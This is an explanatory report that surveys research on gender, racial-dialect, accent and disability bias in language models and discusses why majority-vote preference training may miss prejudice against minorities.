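Safety training may discourage obvious discrimination in hiring while salary estimates still follow the lower pay recorded for women in the training text, but neither study tested this explanation. The actual American pay gap was 16 cents on the dollar in March 2024, larger than the gap in the models' estimates, though real women and men do not have identical résumés.

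In Keita and colleagues' study, names caused only part of the gap in the models' pay estimates. The résumés also described men and women differently, for example as a "technical lead" or a "people manager". When the researchers gave both versions the same description, a male name, title and pronoun still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as ordinary recruiters, but in only one of four acting as senior experts. The male-coded descriptions raised it in all eight cases. Some of that increase may be reasonable, since a technical lead and a people manager can have different jobs. But if people tend to describe equally able women in less technical terms, removing names and pronouns from résumés will close only part of the pay gap.

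## What racist patterns have been measured, and does safety training remove them?

Many recent models slightly favour job applicants with distinctively Black names, but they tend to judge the same message more harshly when it is written in African American English. Safety training, the later stages of training that aim to make a model helpful and harmless, seems to have changed what models write about Black people much more than what they infer from dialect.

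A bias is *overt* if it appears when a question names the group, and *covert* if it appears when the question only implies the group, for instance through dialect.

### One message in two dialects

Linguists study prejudice about speech with the "matched guise" technique, in which people listen to recordings in two languages or dialects and rate the speakers' traits. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted it for language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). They put a tweet in African American English into prompts that never mentioned race, such as "A person who says ... tends to be", and recorded the probability of each adjective that could come next. They then repeated this with a Standard American English version of the tweet, which in one case began "I am so happy" instead of "I be so happy".

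For each adjective, the basic measure is

log(probability after African American English / probability after Standard American English)

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 2% after the first version and 1% after the second, the result is log 2, or 0.69. A positive average over many tweets means the model links the adjective more strongly to African American English.

The researchers used 2,019 tweets with translations, along with unpaired tweets in each dialect, because speakers of different dialects may also write about different things. Their main figures combine the two sets, so differences in topic could explain part of the gaps, although they report consistent results across the sets. They tested 12 versions of five models, the newest of which was GPT-4 from 2023.

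### Traits, jobs and criminal sentences

The adjectives came from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies of Americans' racial stereotypes that began in 1933. The table shows the five adjectives that three OpenAI models associated most strongly with African Americans when asked about them by name, and the five they associated most strongly with African American English.

| Model | African Americans, named | African American English |
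|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, no human feedback | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy |
| GPT-3.5, human feedback | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| GPT-4, human feedback | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the models' covert stereotypes were more negative than any human stereotypes about African Americans recorded in experiments. The comparison is uneven because people in the Princeton studies described a named group, while the models judged tweets written in a dialect. People judging the same tweets might have been harsher than people answering a survey about race.

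The researchers also tested Appalachian English and text with errors, and found that a general dislike of non-standard writing does not adequately explain the results. Each of the eight grammatical features they examined, such as "ain't" and "finna" (about to), evoked the stereotypes on its own, and tweets with more of these features evoked them more strongly.

The models also matched the writers to 84 occupations, and linked African American English most strongly to jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and least strongly to psychologist, professor and economist. Across the 65 jobs in the prestige analysis, the strength of a job's link to African American English explained about 19% of the differences in prestige.

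In the last set of tests, the models decided imaginary trials in which the only evidence was a text the defendant had written. The 2024 preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* gives the rates.

| Outcome | African American English | Standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction for an unspecified crime | 68.7% | 62.1% |
| Death sentence, instead of life, for murder | 27.7% | 22.8% |

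The model decided each case from one tweet, which no real court would do. The researchers counted whichever outcome the model gave the higher probability and didn't ask it to weigh evidence. The rates show that dialect alone can change a model's decision, but not how often this would happen in a deployed system.

### Larger models and human feedback

Larger models predicted text in African American English better than smaller models did, and they showed weaker overt stereotypes but stronger covert ones. Improving a model's performance on a dialect therefore does not necessarily remove its prejudice against the people who use it.

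To examine the effect of human feedback, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, scoring the adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The overt score, which measures what the model said about African Americans, rose from −0.22 to 1.05. The covert score, which measures what it inferred from the dialect, changed from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap between the two scores more than doubled, but only because the overt answers improved. They also warn that human feedback strengthens covert prejudice, but this comparison does not establish that. OpenAI may also have changed other parts of the training between the two models.

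Hofmann and colleagues trace the prejudice to web text, which includes mocking imitations of the dialect. They argue that filters and human feedback remove much of the overt racism because people generally recognise it, but leave prejudice about dialect in place because it goes unnoticed.

### Do newer models still do this?

In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, between January and March 2026. He wrote 15 short self-introductions and 20 messages, each in both dialects with the same content, and asked the models yes-or-no questions about them. The table shows how the share of "yes" answers changed when the text was in African American English.

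| Question | Average change | Models with a change in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker educated? | −69 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker hireable? | −31 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker intelligent? | −18 points | 16 of 19 |
| Does the text express anger? | +15 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the text toxic? | +9 points | 18 of 19 |

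The largest gap, on professionalism, is the easiest to defend, because a model that calls a text unprofessional may only be reflecting how most employers would read it. An employer who acted on that answer would still penalise Black applicants. The answers about intelligence are harder to defend, since the two versions make the same statements. The researcher used only 15 introductions and produced them by applying a list of dialect features, so the exact percentages may not carry over to ordinary writing, but the direction of the gaps was very consistent.

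Törnberg also changed the names in 211 short biographies. Black names raised the share of "hireable" answers in all 19 models, by an average of 3 percentage points. A Black name thus helped slightly, while a Black dialect hurt a great deal, though the two results aren't exactly comparable because the biographies differed from the introductions.

The models still stereotyped people by name in other ways. They tended to rate people with Asian names as more intelligent but less confident, and people with Black names as less self-disciplined. Most of these gaps were only a few points, and 116 of 2,964 individual comparisons were statistically significant.

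A name only implies race, so the hiring tests in which models favoured Black applicants also measured covert bias. The difference may therefore depend less on whether a question mentions race than on whether developers and auditors routinely test how models respond to the particular clue about race. Törnberg suggests something similar, but he did not test the models before and after safety training.

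Other recent studies find the same kind of prejudice, with some exceptions. Smith (2026), in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, interviewed Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji, who had ten open-weight models judge people as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates. The models based their judgments on sentences in Standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English or Nigerian Pidgin. According to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), the models associated different dialects with different stereotypes. Abdullah argues that ordinary tests miss this bias because it lies in a model's probabilities rather than its final text. Törnberg's results suggest it can also appear in the final text if the test varies the dialect.

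In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026), three models often inferred limited schooling or a working-class background from African American English, and were more cautious about the same sentences in Standard American English. But when asked whether the speaker was likely to get into trouble, they typically answered "unlikely" for 14 or 15 of the 15 sentences in either dialect. A user would not have seen any bias in these answers, though one-word answers could hide a small difference in probability.

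*Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models asked to write in the dialect used too few of its grammatical features and kept to stereotyped themes. Their tone was also more positive than that of human writers.

### When models hear an accent

Models that take speech as input can respond to a speaker's accent, but the evidence of bias is less consistent than for written dialect. It also mostly concerns national or regional accents, which are an imperfect guide to race.

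*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) tested three speech models on six accents. The replies were about equally respectful across accents, with 88% of comparisons tied, but some were less helpful. One model's average helpfulness score was 0.59 points higher for a Southern British accent than for an Eastern European one. For another model, the largest gap between accents was 0.14 points. When an AI judge picked the best and worst replies from small groups, no accent differed significantly from mainstream American English.

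Bias also varies by task. *VIBE* (2026) measured how much models' open-ended answers changed with the speaker's accent, then repeated the test on recordings of 24 other speakers. In the repeat test, accent bias was again highest when the models gave advice (average score 8.25) and lowest when they reviewed job candidates (1.97). The models that were most biased on the first recordings also tended to be most biased on the second, so the differences between models are unlikely to be due to chance.

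A speaker's accent may have very little effect on how accurately audio models answer questions with correct answers. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) found that nine audio models were fairly robust to demographic differences and more sensitive to the language and to the order of the answer options. One model's accuracy in English was between 78.8% and 80.5% for American, British and Indian speakers, but reversing the order of the options lowered it by up to 5.3 points. These results only measure accuracy, and a model could understand a speaker perfectly and still judge them less favorably because of their accent.

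### Stereotypes in models that pass bias tests

Psychologists have long known that people who sincerely support equality can still make stereotyped associations. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar mismatch in language models. Their 2024 preprint, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, reports that on one standard test of overt bias, GPT-4 gave the correct answer, that it lacked enough information, to 98% of questions designed to invite a stereotype.

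Their first test adapts the Implicit Association Test. The model receives a list of words and must write one of two group labels, such as "girl" or "boy", beside each. For a test of gender and science, the score is

(share of the "girl" words that are humanities subjects) + (share of the "boy" words that are sciences) − 1

A score of 0 means no association and 1 means a complete association. In a typical answer, GPT-4 gave "girl" five humanities subjects and two sciences, and "boy" the reverse, which scores 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. With the labels "black" and "white", GPT-4 put "white" beside all eight pleasant words and "black" beside all eight unpleasant ones, for a score of 1.

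In the second test, the model writes profiles of two people and then decides which person gets which role. GPT-4 was more likely to recommend a Black candidate for a secretarial job and a white candidate for an executive one.

Bai and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health (including age and disability). They found significant associations for 19 of the stereotypes and biased decisions for 19. The preprint's test statistics imply average effects of about 0.42 standard deviations for the associations and 0.22 for the decisions, both fairly small by the usual conventions. Race produced the strongest effects. The models tended to favour gay people, so not every bias was against the marginalised group.

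There are good reasons not to assume these associations are prejudice. The association test makes the model choose between two labels, and a model could treat this as a request to complete a familiar pattern. Bai and colleagues do not necessarily want a model to score zero, because such a model might be unable to recognise stereotypes. They also caution against comparing the scores with human ones, since the human test measures reaction times.

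Some of the most dramatic results may not be entirely about race, because the words "black" and "white" also name colours, which have their own links with mourning or purity. Consistent with this, the racial associations were weaker when the test used African or Arab names, and disappeared for Asian and Hispanic names.

The decision test partly addresses this objection, because assigning someone a worse job harms them whatever the model "believes". GPT-4's association scores also predicted its decisions, with the odds of a biased decision about 2.7 times higher at complete association than at none. However, GPT-4 did both tasks in the same conversation, so its first answer could have influenced its second.

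The result seems to contradict the résumé audits in which later models favoured Black applicants. One likely reason is that the audits kept qualifications the same and asked about each applicant separately, while Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 invent the candidates and give one of them the lesser job. GPT-4 was less biased when it answered yes or no about one person at a time. For example, it approved of female students studying science 91% of the time.

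Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, found a similar effect of comparison. They had three models rate the tweets from Hofmann and colleagues' study on 12 traits, such as politeness and laziness. DeepSeek-V3's average rating gap between the dialects was 52% larger when it rated both versions of a tweet together than when it rated them separately. Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in did not remove the bias, and in side-by-side ratings it increased the bias for two of the three. A model that ranks job applicants against each other may therefore show more bias than a test of single applicants would suggest.

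### Why human feedback could miss dialect

The mathematics of preference training may explain why overt answers improve while covert judgements stay the same. Training multiplies the odds of one answer to a prompt over another by e^(d/β), where d is the first answer's reward score minus the second's, and β sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Suppose a user asks what Black people are like, and raters have taught the reward model to score a hostile answer three points below a kind one. With β at 0.1, tuning divides the odds of the hostile answer by e³⁰, or about ten trillion. Now suppose the prompt is a tweet in African American English, and the model is twice as likely to call the writer careless as careful. If the reward model gives both descriptions the same score, tuning multiplies those odds by e⁰, or 1, so the model is still twice as likely to say "careless" afterward.

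Raters could easily leave those scores equal, because they usually see answers to only one version of a message, and calling its writer careless may look like a fair opinion. The unfairness shows only when someone compares that answer with the answer to the other version. Raters may also share the prejudice, as the annotators who labelled harmless tweets in the dialect as offensive probably did. Their feedback could then make the model's prejudice worse.

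The formula treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for all of them, so a lesson about named groups might carry over to dialect. A controlled experiment could settle this. Researchers would make three copies of one base model and give each the same amount of preference training:

- the first copy would learn only from comparisons about helpfulness;
- the second would also learn from comparisons in which raters reject offensive statements about race;
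- the third would learn from both of these and from comparisons in which raters see the answers to both dialect versions and reward equal treatment.

If the explanation is right, the second copy should improve only on overt tests, and the third on both overt and covert ones. If the second copy also improved on dialect, ordinary safety training would be more effective than Hofmann and colleagues suggest.

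### Can training reduce covert bias?

Targeted methods have reduced covert bias in some tests, although *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (Lin and Li, 2025) describes research on such methods as still limited. Karvonen and Marks, for example, shrank the hiring gaps between Black and white names by changing models' internal calculations. That method should be worth trying on dialect bias, since it does not depend on raters noticing the bias.

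Kondapally and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the dialect pairs, teaching it to give the African American English version of each tweet the same ratings it had given the Standard American English version. When the model rated tweets separately, the average gap between dialects shrank for half of the 12 traits. The paper's introduction lists intelligence and articulation among the traits that improved, but its detailed results report that the gaps for both grew.

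In side-by-side ratings, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight. The target ratings came from tweets presented to the model one at a time, which may be why the training carried over poorly to direct comparisons. Instructing the model to be fair reduced the bias in side-by-side ratings and sometimes worked better than the extra training, but the results varied with the wording and between runs.

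## What ableist patterns have been measured in language models?

Language models usually recognise open contempt for disabled people. They are less reliable at recognising condescension, such as praising a blind person for dressing well, and they sometimes write it themselves. Their advice also covers some disabilities much better than others.

### Why disability is hard to learn from averages

"Disability" covers conditions that may have little in common. Captions, for example, help deaf viewers but not blind ones. *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (2018) argues that this variety is the greatest difference between disability groups and other protected groups. A dataset may include too few people with a particular type and severity of disability for a model to find a pattern, and developers often discard unusual records as noise. Keeping those records makes learning harder and can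 produce a complicated model that memorises quirks of its training data.

Disabled people have such varied combinations of conditions that even a large dataset can contain few examples of each. Suppose a dataset covers 100,000 people, one in six of whom is disabled, and sorts their conditions into nine broad categories. Because people can have more than one condition, there are 511 possible combinations, with an average of about 33 disabled people in each. If the dataset also records three degrees of severity for every category, there are over 262,000 combinations, more than the number of people in the dataset. Collecting a balanced sample, the usual remedy for a small group, is therefore close to impossible. Verfassungsblog (2026) quotes a 2019 warning by Guo and colleagues that AI techniques may overlook disabled people as outliers even when the data include them.

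Safeguards can also miss small groups. *Identities are not Interchangeable* (2025) notes that New York City's rules for auditing automated hiring tools let auditors exclude any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The paper discusses this as a problem for small racial groups, but many individual disabilities would also fall below such a threshold.

In Wang and colleagues' tests, chatbots were asked to answer as a person with impaired vision. Their answers often resembled imitations by people without impaired vision more than answers from people who have it. This may be because non-disabled people write much of the text about disability.

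### Treviranus's argument

Jutta Treviranus, founder of the Inclusive Design Research Centre in Toronto, has spent decades asking people what they need to thrive. In *The tyranny of the average*, published in University Affairs, she calls a plot of their answers a "human starburst". About 80% of the points fall in the central 20% of the space, and the other 20% are spread across the rest. She places the needs of disabled people at the edges and argues that any statistical finding is accurate for the average person, less accurate further out and wrong at the edges.

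Funktionsrätt Sverige's *AI som inte diskriminerar* (2019) recounts how Treviranus took part in a Canadian project in 2016 that tested models for driverless vehicles at a road junction. Her friend Alice always crosses junctions backwards in her wheelchair, and the models would have run Alice over. The developers promised that more data would solve the problem, but in the next test every model would still have run her over. More recordings of ordinary crossings may well not help, since nearly everyone in them moves in the direction they face.

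*Artificial Intelligence (AI) vs. Difference* (Treviranus, 2024) argues that even full proportional representation of disabled people would not help, because the machine would "still side with the statistically average". At a workshop held by the web standards body W3C, a speaker from Treviranus's We Count project described this bias in statistical methods as more fundamental than gaps in the data or prejudiced labels.

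Treviranus's argument holds for a model that must give everyone the same answer or lacks information about the person, but it is too strong as a claim about all statistical learning. A flexible model that receives the relevant information can make one prediction for people who travel backwards and another for everyone else. A language model can do something similar when a user mentions being deaf, and its training weights rare continuations in proportion to how often they occur. Treviranus also calls AI life-changing when it translates speech, sound or images into accessible forms, which it could hardly do if it worked only for typical people.

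Her argument is more persuasive as a warning that, for a system to learn a rare case, the case has to appear in the data, the system has to recognise it in time, and developers have to test for it. Unlike a chatbot, a car approaching Alice can't ask her what she needs.

There is little direct evidence on whether language models give worse answers about rarer disabilities. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher, 2026) cites work by Panda and colleagues in which questions that mentioned a disability received answers with more factual errors and stereotypes than neutral questions did. This suggests a problem with disability in general, but doesn't show that the problem is worse for rarer disabilities.

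### Which disabilities do models leave out?

For *Who Gets Left Behind?*, Dash, Bangera and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models 35 general questions about accessibility, such as how to make workplaces more welcoming to disabled people. They counted how many of nine disability categories each answer addressed. The best model, GPT-4.1, covered 64% of the categories on average, and the worst covered 44%. The table shows how often answers addressed six of the categories.

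| Category | Range across 17 models | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | 74–94% | 91% |
| Mobility | 71–89% | 89% |
| Hearing | 60–86% | 80% |
| Mental health | 23–63% | 51% |
| Genetic and developmental | 14–43% | 40% |
| Speech | 11–34% | 26% |

GPT-4.1 gave several concrete details about vision in 34% of its answers, but never gave several about mental health or about genetic and developmental conditions. A hospital manager might get advice about ramps and screen readers, but nothing about patients who stammer.

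Larger models did not reliably cover more categories. Among Meta's Llama models, the 1-billion-parameter model covered more than the 8-billion one, though the 70-billion one covered the most. When Dash and colleagues told four mid-sized models to cover all nine categories where relevant, coverage rose by only three to five percentage points.

The test measured what the models mentioned rather than what they could have said, so it isn't good evidence that they can't handle less familiar disabilities. The researchers also limited answers to 512 tokens, roughly 400 words, which left little room for practical advice on nine categories. A better test of Treviranus's argument would ask about one condition at a time and check whether accuracy falls as the conditions become rarer.

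### When the word "deaf" made a sentence toxic

Older language models and word embeddings showed a cruder bias. They gave more negative or toxic scores to sentences containing disability terms, according to Bombieri and colleagues' account of earlier studies by Hutchinson and colleagues (2020) and Venkit and colleagues. Both teams changed the words for people in otherwise identical sentences and compared the scores. If "I am a deaf person" scores as more toxic than "I am a person", the mention of deafness must be responsible. Dash and colleagues report that a 2023 study by Venkit and colleagues also found disability bias in commercial services that rate sentiment and toxicity.

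If disability words often appear in unhappy or abusive text, a model can learn from those averages to treat the words as negative. A moderation tool with this bias could hide disabled people's posts about their own lives. But the results showing this bias are now mainly of historical interest. Bombieri and colleagues cite research by Li and colleagues that found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote more positively about disability than earlier models did.

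### Toxic or ableist?

More recent studies compare models' judgements with those of disabled people. Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, collected 200 comments, 175 of them ableist. They asked 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people to rate up to ten comments each, on scales from 1 to 10. Four language models rated all 200. The table shows the average ratings for the ableist comments.

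| Rater | How toxic? | How ableist? |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 7.15 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | 6.19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.28 | 7.73 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.50 | 8.23 |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.91 | 7.34 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.32 | 5.49 |

The models' ratings were not consistently closer to those of the non-disabled majority. On toxicity, every model except Llama was closer to the non-disabled raters, though Claude only barely. On ableism, every model except Gemini was closer to the disabled raters. GPT-4 and Claude were therefore closer to the disabled raters only when asked about ableism by name, which resembles the difference between overt and covert racial bias. This matters for moderation because an automated filter may check only whether a comment is toxic.

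The models had the most trouble with comments that sound kind. Disabled people gave a toxicity rating of 9.67 to a comment that called autism a gift that makes people smart, while GPT-4 gave it 3.80. Claude and Llama also made the opposite mistake, giving ableism ratings of 6.6 and 6.0 to a comment explaining that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur. Disabled people rated that comment 1.33.

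Some of the gap between disabled and non-disabled people may come from how Phutane and colleagues chose the comments. They searched for posts in which disabled people had called out ableism, so disabled people had already objected to many of the comments. Unlike the models, the human raters also received definitions of toxicity and ableism.

The study also tested three toxicity classifiers, programs built for moderation. They gave the ableist comments average scores between 3.3 and 4.0, far below the disabled raters' 7.07. The size of that gap is hard to interpret because a classifier's score often estimates how likely people are to object to a comment, not how harmful it is. Comparing rankings avoids this problem, and each classifier's ranking of the comments had a correlation of only 0.36 to 0.57 with the disabled raters' ranking.

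Another 40 disabled people reviewed the models' explanations of why comments were ableist, and many found them vague, clinical or judgemental. One comment claimed that blind people can't have light-sensitive migraines. Claude replied that the comment reflected a misunderstanding of disability, but it didn't mention that many blind people have some sight, which a disabled participant pointed out.

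### Disabled people in two countries

For *Disability Across Cultures*, Phutane and Vashistha (2025) had 130 disabled Americans and 45 disabled Indians rate 100 of the same comments, 85 of them ableist. The two groups' average ableism ratings for those 85 were similar, at 6.47 and 6.97, but they disagreed sharply about particular comments. Americans gave "It's amazing how positive you are!" an average of 5.28, while Indians gave it 1.63 and often saw such remarks as encouragement. "Are you sure your partner loves you?" averaged 0.67 among Americans, who thought it rude but not ableist, and 8.13 among Indians. Consulting disabled people does not produce a single correct answer, as is also true of labels from other target groups.

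The researchers also tested eight models. The four American models rated the ableist comments 8.56 for ableism on average, higher than either group of people did. The four Indian models averaged 6.10, and Phutane and Vashistha conclude that Indian models underrate harm. The Indian models did underrate toxicity, but two of them, Nanda and Gajendra, had average ableism ratings within 0.1 points of the Indian participants'. The low overall average came mostly from a third model, Airavata, which averaged 4.01.

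The American models often gave lower toxicity ratings in Hindi than in English. Their average rating for "What is wrong with you?" was 8.32 in English and 3.17 in Hindi, although Indian participants' ratings were generally consistent across the languages. According to the paper's abstract, all eight models were more lenient in Hindi, but the paper's tests found no significant difference between the languages for one of them, Nanda.

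Results for one version of a model may not hold for the next. Gemini gave the lowest ableism ratings of any language model in the first study (5.49) and the highest in the second (9.32), which used a newer version of Gemini and half as many comments. The models in both studies are now well out of date, so the exact gaps are a poor guide to current systems.

### Anti-autistic language

In *Beyond Keywords*, Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2025) found that four small open models often judged sentences about autism by individual words. The models tended to label sentences containing "aspie" as ableist, even when autistic writers used it to describe themselves. They also tended to accept descriptions of autism as a deficit or illness, despite receiving 58 examples in which people had labelled such language anti-autistic. The researchers checked the models' answers against 283 sentences whose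 labels two autistic graduate students agreed on.

The models reproduced the labels of annotators biased against autistic people better than those of annotators who were accepting. Telling a model to answer as someone with many autistic traits, or giving it examples of such people's labels, helped little.

These results are reasonable evidence about small models, with seven to nine billion parameters, but weaker evidence about how well larger models understand context. The models also had to explain each decision in under five words, and almost anyone's explanations would sound like reactions to keywords at that length.

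### Dependent or inspiring

Models can also stereotype disabled people in what they write. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (Park, Beltran and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to play four students working on a group assignment. The researchers ran the simulation 120 times, labelling a different student autistic in each quarter of the runs, and interviewed the characters after each conversation.

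The non-autistic characters reported difficulties in 58% of conversations with an autistic partner and 43% of those with a non-autistic one. They said they had treated the autistic character differently because of autism 77% of the time. The autistic characters rated their treatment at 9.2 out of 10, and the model often described them as grateful for help. Park and colleagues conclude that the model treats autistic people as socially dependent, and contrast this with the "double empathy problem", the idea that autistic and non-autistic people have trouble understanding each other.

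Several of the interview questions asked directly whether autism had caused problems or different treatment, which may have prompted some of these answers. The 58% and 43% figures are better evidence because they come from a question that did not mention autism. But the study did not compare the simulation with real group work, where autistic students might also report difficulties or want accommodations. It therefore shows that the model consistently associates the word "autistic" with certain expectations, but it does not measure how inaccurate those expectations are.

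Bombieri and colleagues found a more flattering stereotype when they had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral write social media posts as people with a disability, including blindness, deafness, cerebral palsy and depression. Each model wrote 360 of these posts and another 360 as "a person". Compared with Reddit posts by disabled people, the posts the models wrote as disabled people were too positive and often left out distress and everyday difficulties.

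Like other flattering stereotypes, these idealised portraits can do harm. They can make barriers such as inaccessible buildings look like tests of character, and exclude disabled people who are angry or bored. Disabled raters in Phutane and colleagues' study objected to compliments that reflected the same attitude.

Reddit may exaggerate the contrast, since people often post there when they want help. Another comparison in the study avoids this problem by using only the models' posts. Topics such as careers and entertainment were more strongly associated with people whose disability the prompt did not mention, so the cheerful posts were also exclusionary in this respect.

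Bombieri and colleagues suggest that efforts to remove negative bias may have overcorrected. That fits the shift towards more positive text in newer models. But inspirational stories about disabled people are also common in the media, so the models could have learned the pattern from their training text. Comparing a base model with its tuned versions, as Gadhia and colleagues did for gender, would help distinguish between these explanations.

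Park and colleagues describe a study in which ChatGPT compared two résumés that were identical except for disability-related content. It often overpraised the candidate whose résumé mentioned disability while subtly playing down that person's experience. Phutane and Vashistha report that Glazko and colleagues reduced this kind of hiring bias by training a model on principles of inclusion and disability justice.

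### Disabled readers who preferred the AI

*Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026) reports the most favourable result for AI. The researchers used GPT-4o to write seven short stories about disabled characters. Then 110 disabled people marked ableist phrases, explained the problem and suggested corrections, and the researchers combined these responses into one set of human annotations per story. GPT-4o annotated the same stories, and 106 disabled people compared the two sets without knowing that one came from people.

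Participants agreed with the AI and human annotations 72.3% of the time each. Overall, 43.9% preferred the AI's, 23.4% preferred the human ones, and the rest had no preference. Participants liked the plain language and consistency of the AI's annotations, although some found them cold or thought they removed important parts of a character's identity. They valued the human annotations for their emotional depth and knowledge of disabled people's lives.

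This is good evidence that a model can give disabled readers useful explanations of ableist language. It also fits the pattern in Phutane and colleagues' ratings, since GPT-4o was prompted to look for every explicitly or subtly ableist phrase. It doesn't show that the model would notice the same phrases during ordinary moderation, or avoid them in its own writing. In one of the stories GPT-4o wrote, a blind character felt "a sense of accomplishment" as the smell of her freshly brewed coffee filled the room, and a third of the participants considered this ableist.

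The preference for the AI may partly reflect how the researchers prepared the human version. They merged comments from many people by having GPT-4o draft summaries, which they then edited. Some participants complained that the result was wordy or that its corrections did not match its explanations. A single skilled disabled editor might have done better. All the participants had a degree and some training in diversity or disability, so people without that background might judge the annotations differently.

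The study also can't show how much ableism either version missed, because participants rated only the sentences that an annotator had flagged. Measuring that would require disabled people to read every sentence, preferably in stories written by people, before seeing any annotations. Researchers would also have to decide what counts as a miss, since Smith and colleagues found low agreement among the original annotators about which sentences were ableist, with kappa scores between 0.18 and 0.40.

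## When is majority judgement a fair guide for a model?

Majority judgement is a good guide to a question of fact if each person is more likely to be right than wrong and people don't all make the same mistakes. Often neither condition holds for questions about a minority. On questions about how to treat a minority, a vote shows what most people want, but not whether that treatment is fair.

### What majorities are good at

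In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published a theorem about groups that vote between two answers, one of which is correct. If n judges (an odd number) vote independently and each has a probability p of being right, the probability that the majority is right is

Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where the sum covers every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of n. If p is above one half, this probability rises towards 1 as more judges join. If p is below one half, it falls towards 0.

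| Number of judges | Majority right, if each judge is right 60% of the time | Majority right, if each judge is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

A crowd of mediocre judges can be very reliable, which is the best argument for majority-vote labels. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, a single judge is more likely to be right than the majority of 101.

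Shared prejudice undermines both of the theorem's conditions. It makes people less competent, because it pushes them towards wrong answers about the group it targets. In the earlier example of an insult that only one annotator in ten recognised, adding annotators made the correct label less likely to win. Prejudice also makes people's judgements less independent, because they often learned it from the same sources. If 101 people repeat what they read in one newspaper, and the newspaper is right 60% of the time, their majority is right 60% of the time.

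A majority can be less accurate than its individual members, even when each member is right more often than not. Suppose that 101 annotators independently answer questions about a minority group. On half of the questions, no stereotype affects their answers, and each annotator is right 90% of the time. On the other half, a common stereotype points to the wrong answer, and each annotator is right 30% of the time. Each annotator is therefore right 60% of the time overall, but the majority gets nearly all of the first half right and nearly all of the second half wrong, so its accuracy is about 50%. A developer who checks only the annotators' overall accuracy would not notice this.

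### Questions of fact and questions of treatment

Condorcet's theorem assumes that a correct answer exists. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, illustrate this with a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess came very close to the true weight. They argue that morality is different because no measurement can settle a moral question.

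Many labelling tasks mix the two kinds of question. Whether a phrase insults blind people depends partly on facts, such as what it means and how blind readers take it, and the majority view among blind readers would be good evidence of those facts. Whether a website should delete the phrase also depends on how much weight to give to hurt feelings and to free speech. Counting votes doesn't show how much each should matter in the way that averaging guesses shows how much an ox weighs.

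Some philosophers think that moral questions have correct answers. Condorcet's theorem could then apply to them, but only if most people were more likely to be right than wrong. History gives little reason to expect that on questions about minorities. Talat and colleagues mention past support for slavery and homophobia, and the hostility to Roma people that most of the population in parts of Europe still shares.

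Another defence of majority rule is that it gives everyone an equal say in decisions that bind them all. But in a democracy the losing side can campaign to change the result, and legal rights limit what it can lose. People who disagree with a model's training labels usually have neither protection. Talat and colleagues call deriving moral rules from collected judgements "populism without democracy".

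### Which preferences should count?

Preference training counts what people choose, regardless of why they choose it or how strongly they feel. Several thinkers who accept that preferences matter have argued that some preferences should not be counted.

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, about what someone gets for themselves, from external preferences, about what other people get. He argued that a fair count should include only personal preferences. In one of his examples, racists want a scarce medicine to go to a white patient, although a Black patient needs it more. Suppose the medicine would bring the Black patient 10 units of benefit and the white patient 6. If 100 onlookers would each get 0.05 units of satisfaction from seeing the white patient treated, the total for treating him rises to 11, and he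 gets the medicine because of their prejudice.

Dworkin called this a form of double counting, because other people's wishes add weight to the white patient's claim. Another legal philosopher, H. L. A. Hart, replied that nobody's preference counts twice, since each onlooker adds only their own. Dworkin's rule also excludes well-meaning external preferences, such as a sighted person's wish for websites to work with screen readers. A small group may need allies like this to win any vote.

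The rule is also difficult to apply. Dworkin recognised that a white student's wish for white classmates is a personal preference about his own company, yet it rests on prejudice. A rater's choice between two chatbot answers reveals even less about motives. Dworkin proposed legal rights that block the kinds of decisions prejudice is likely to influence, so that officials would not have to sort preferences one by one.

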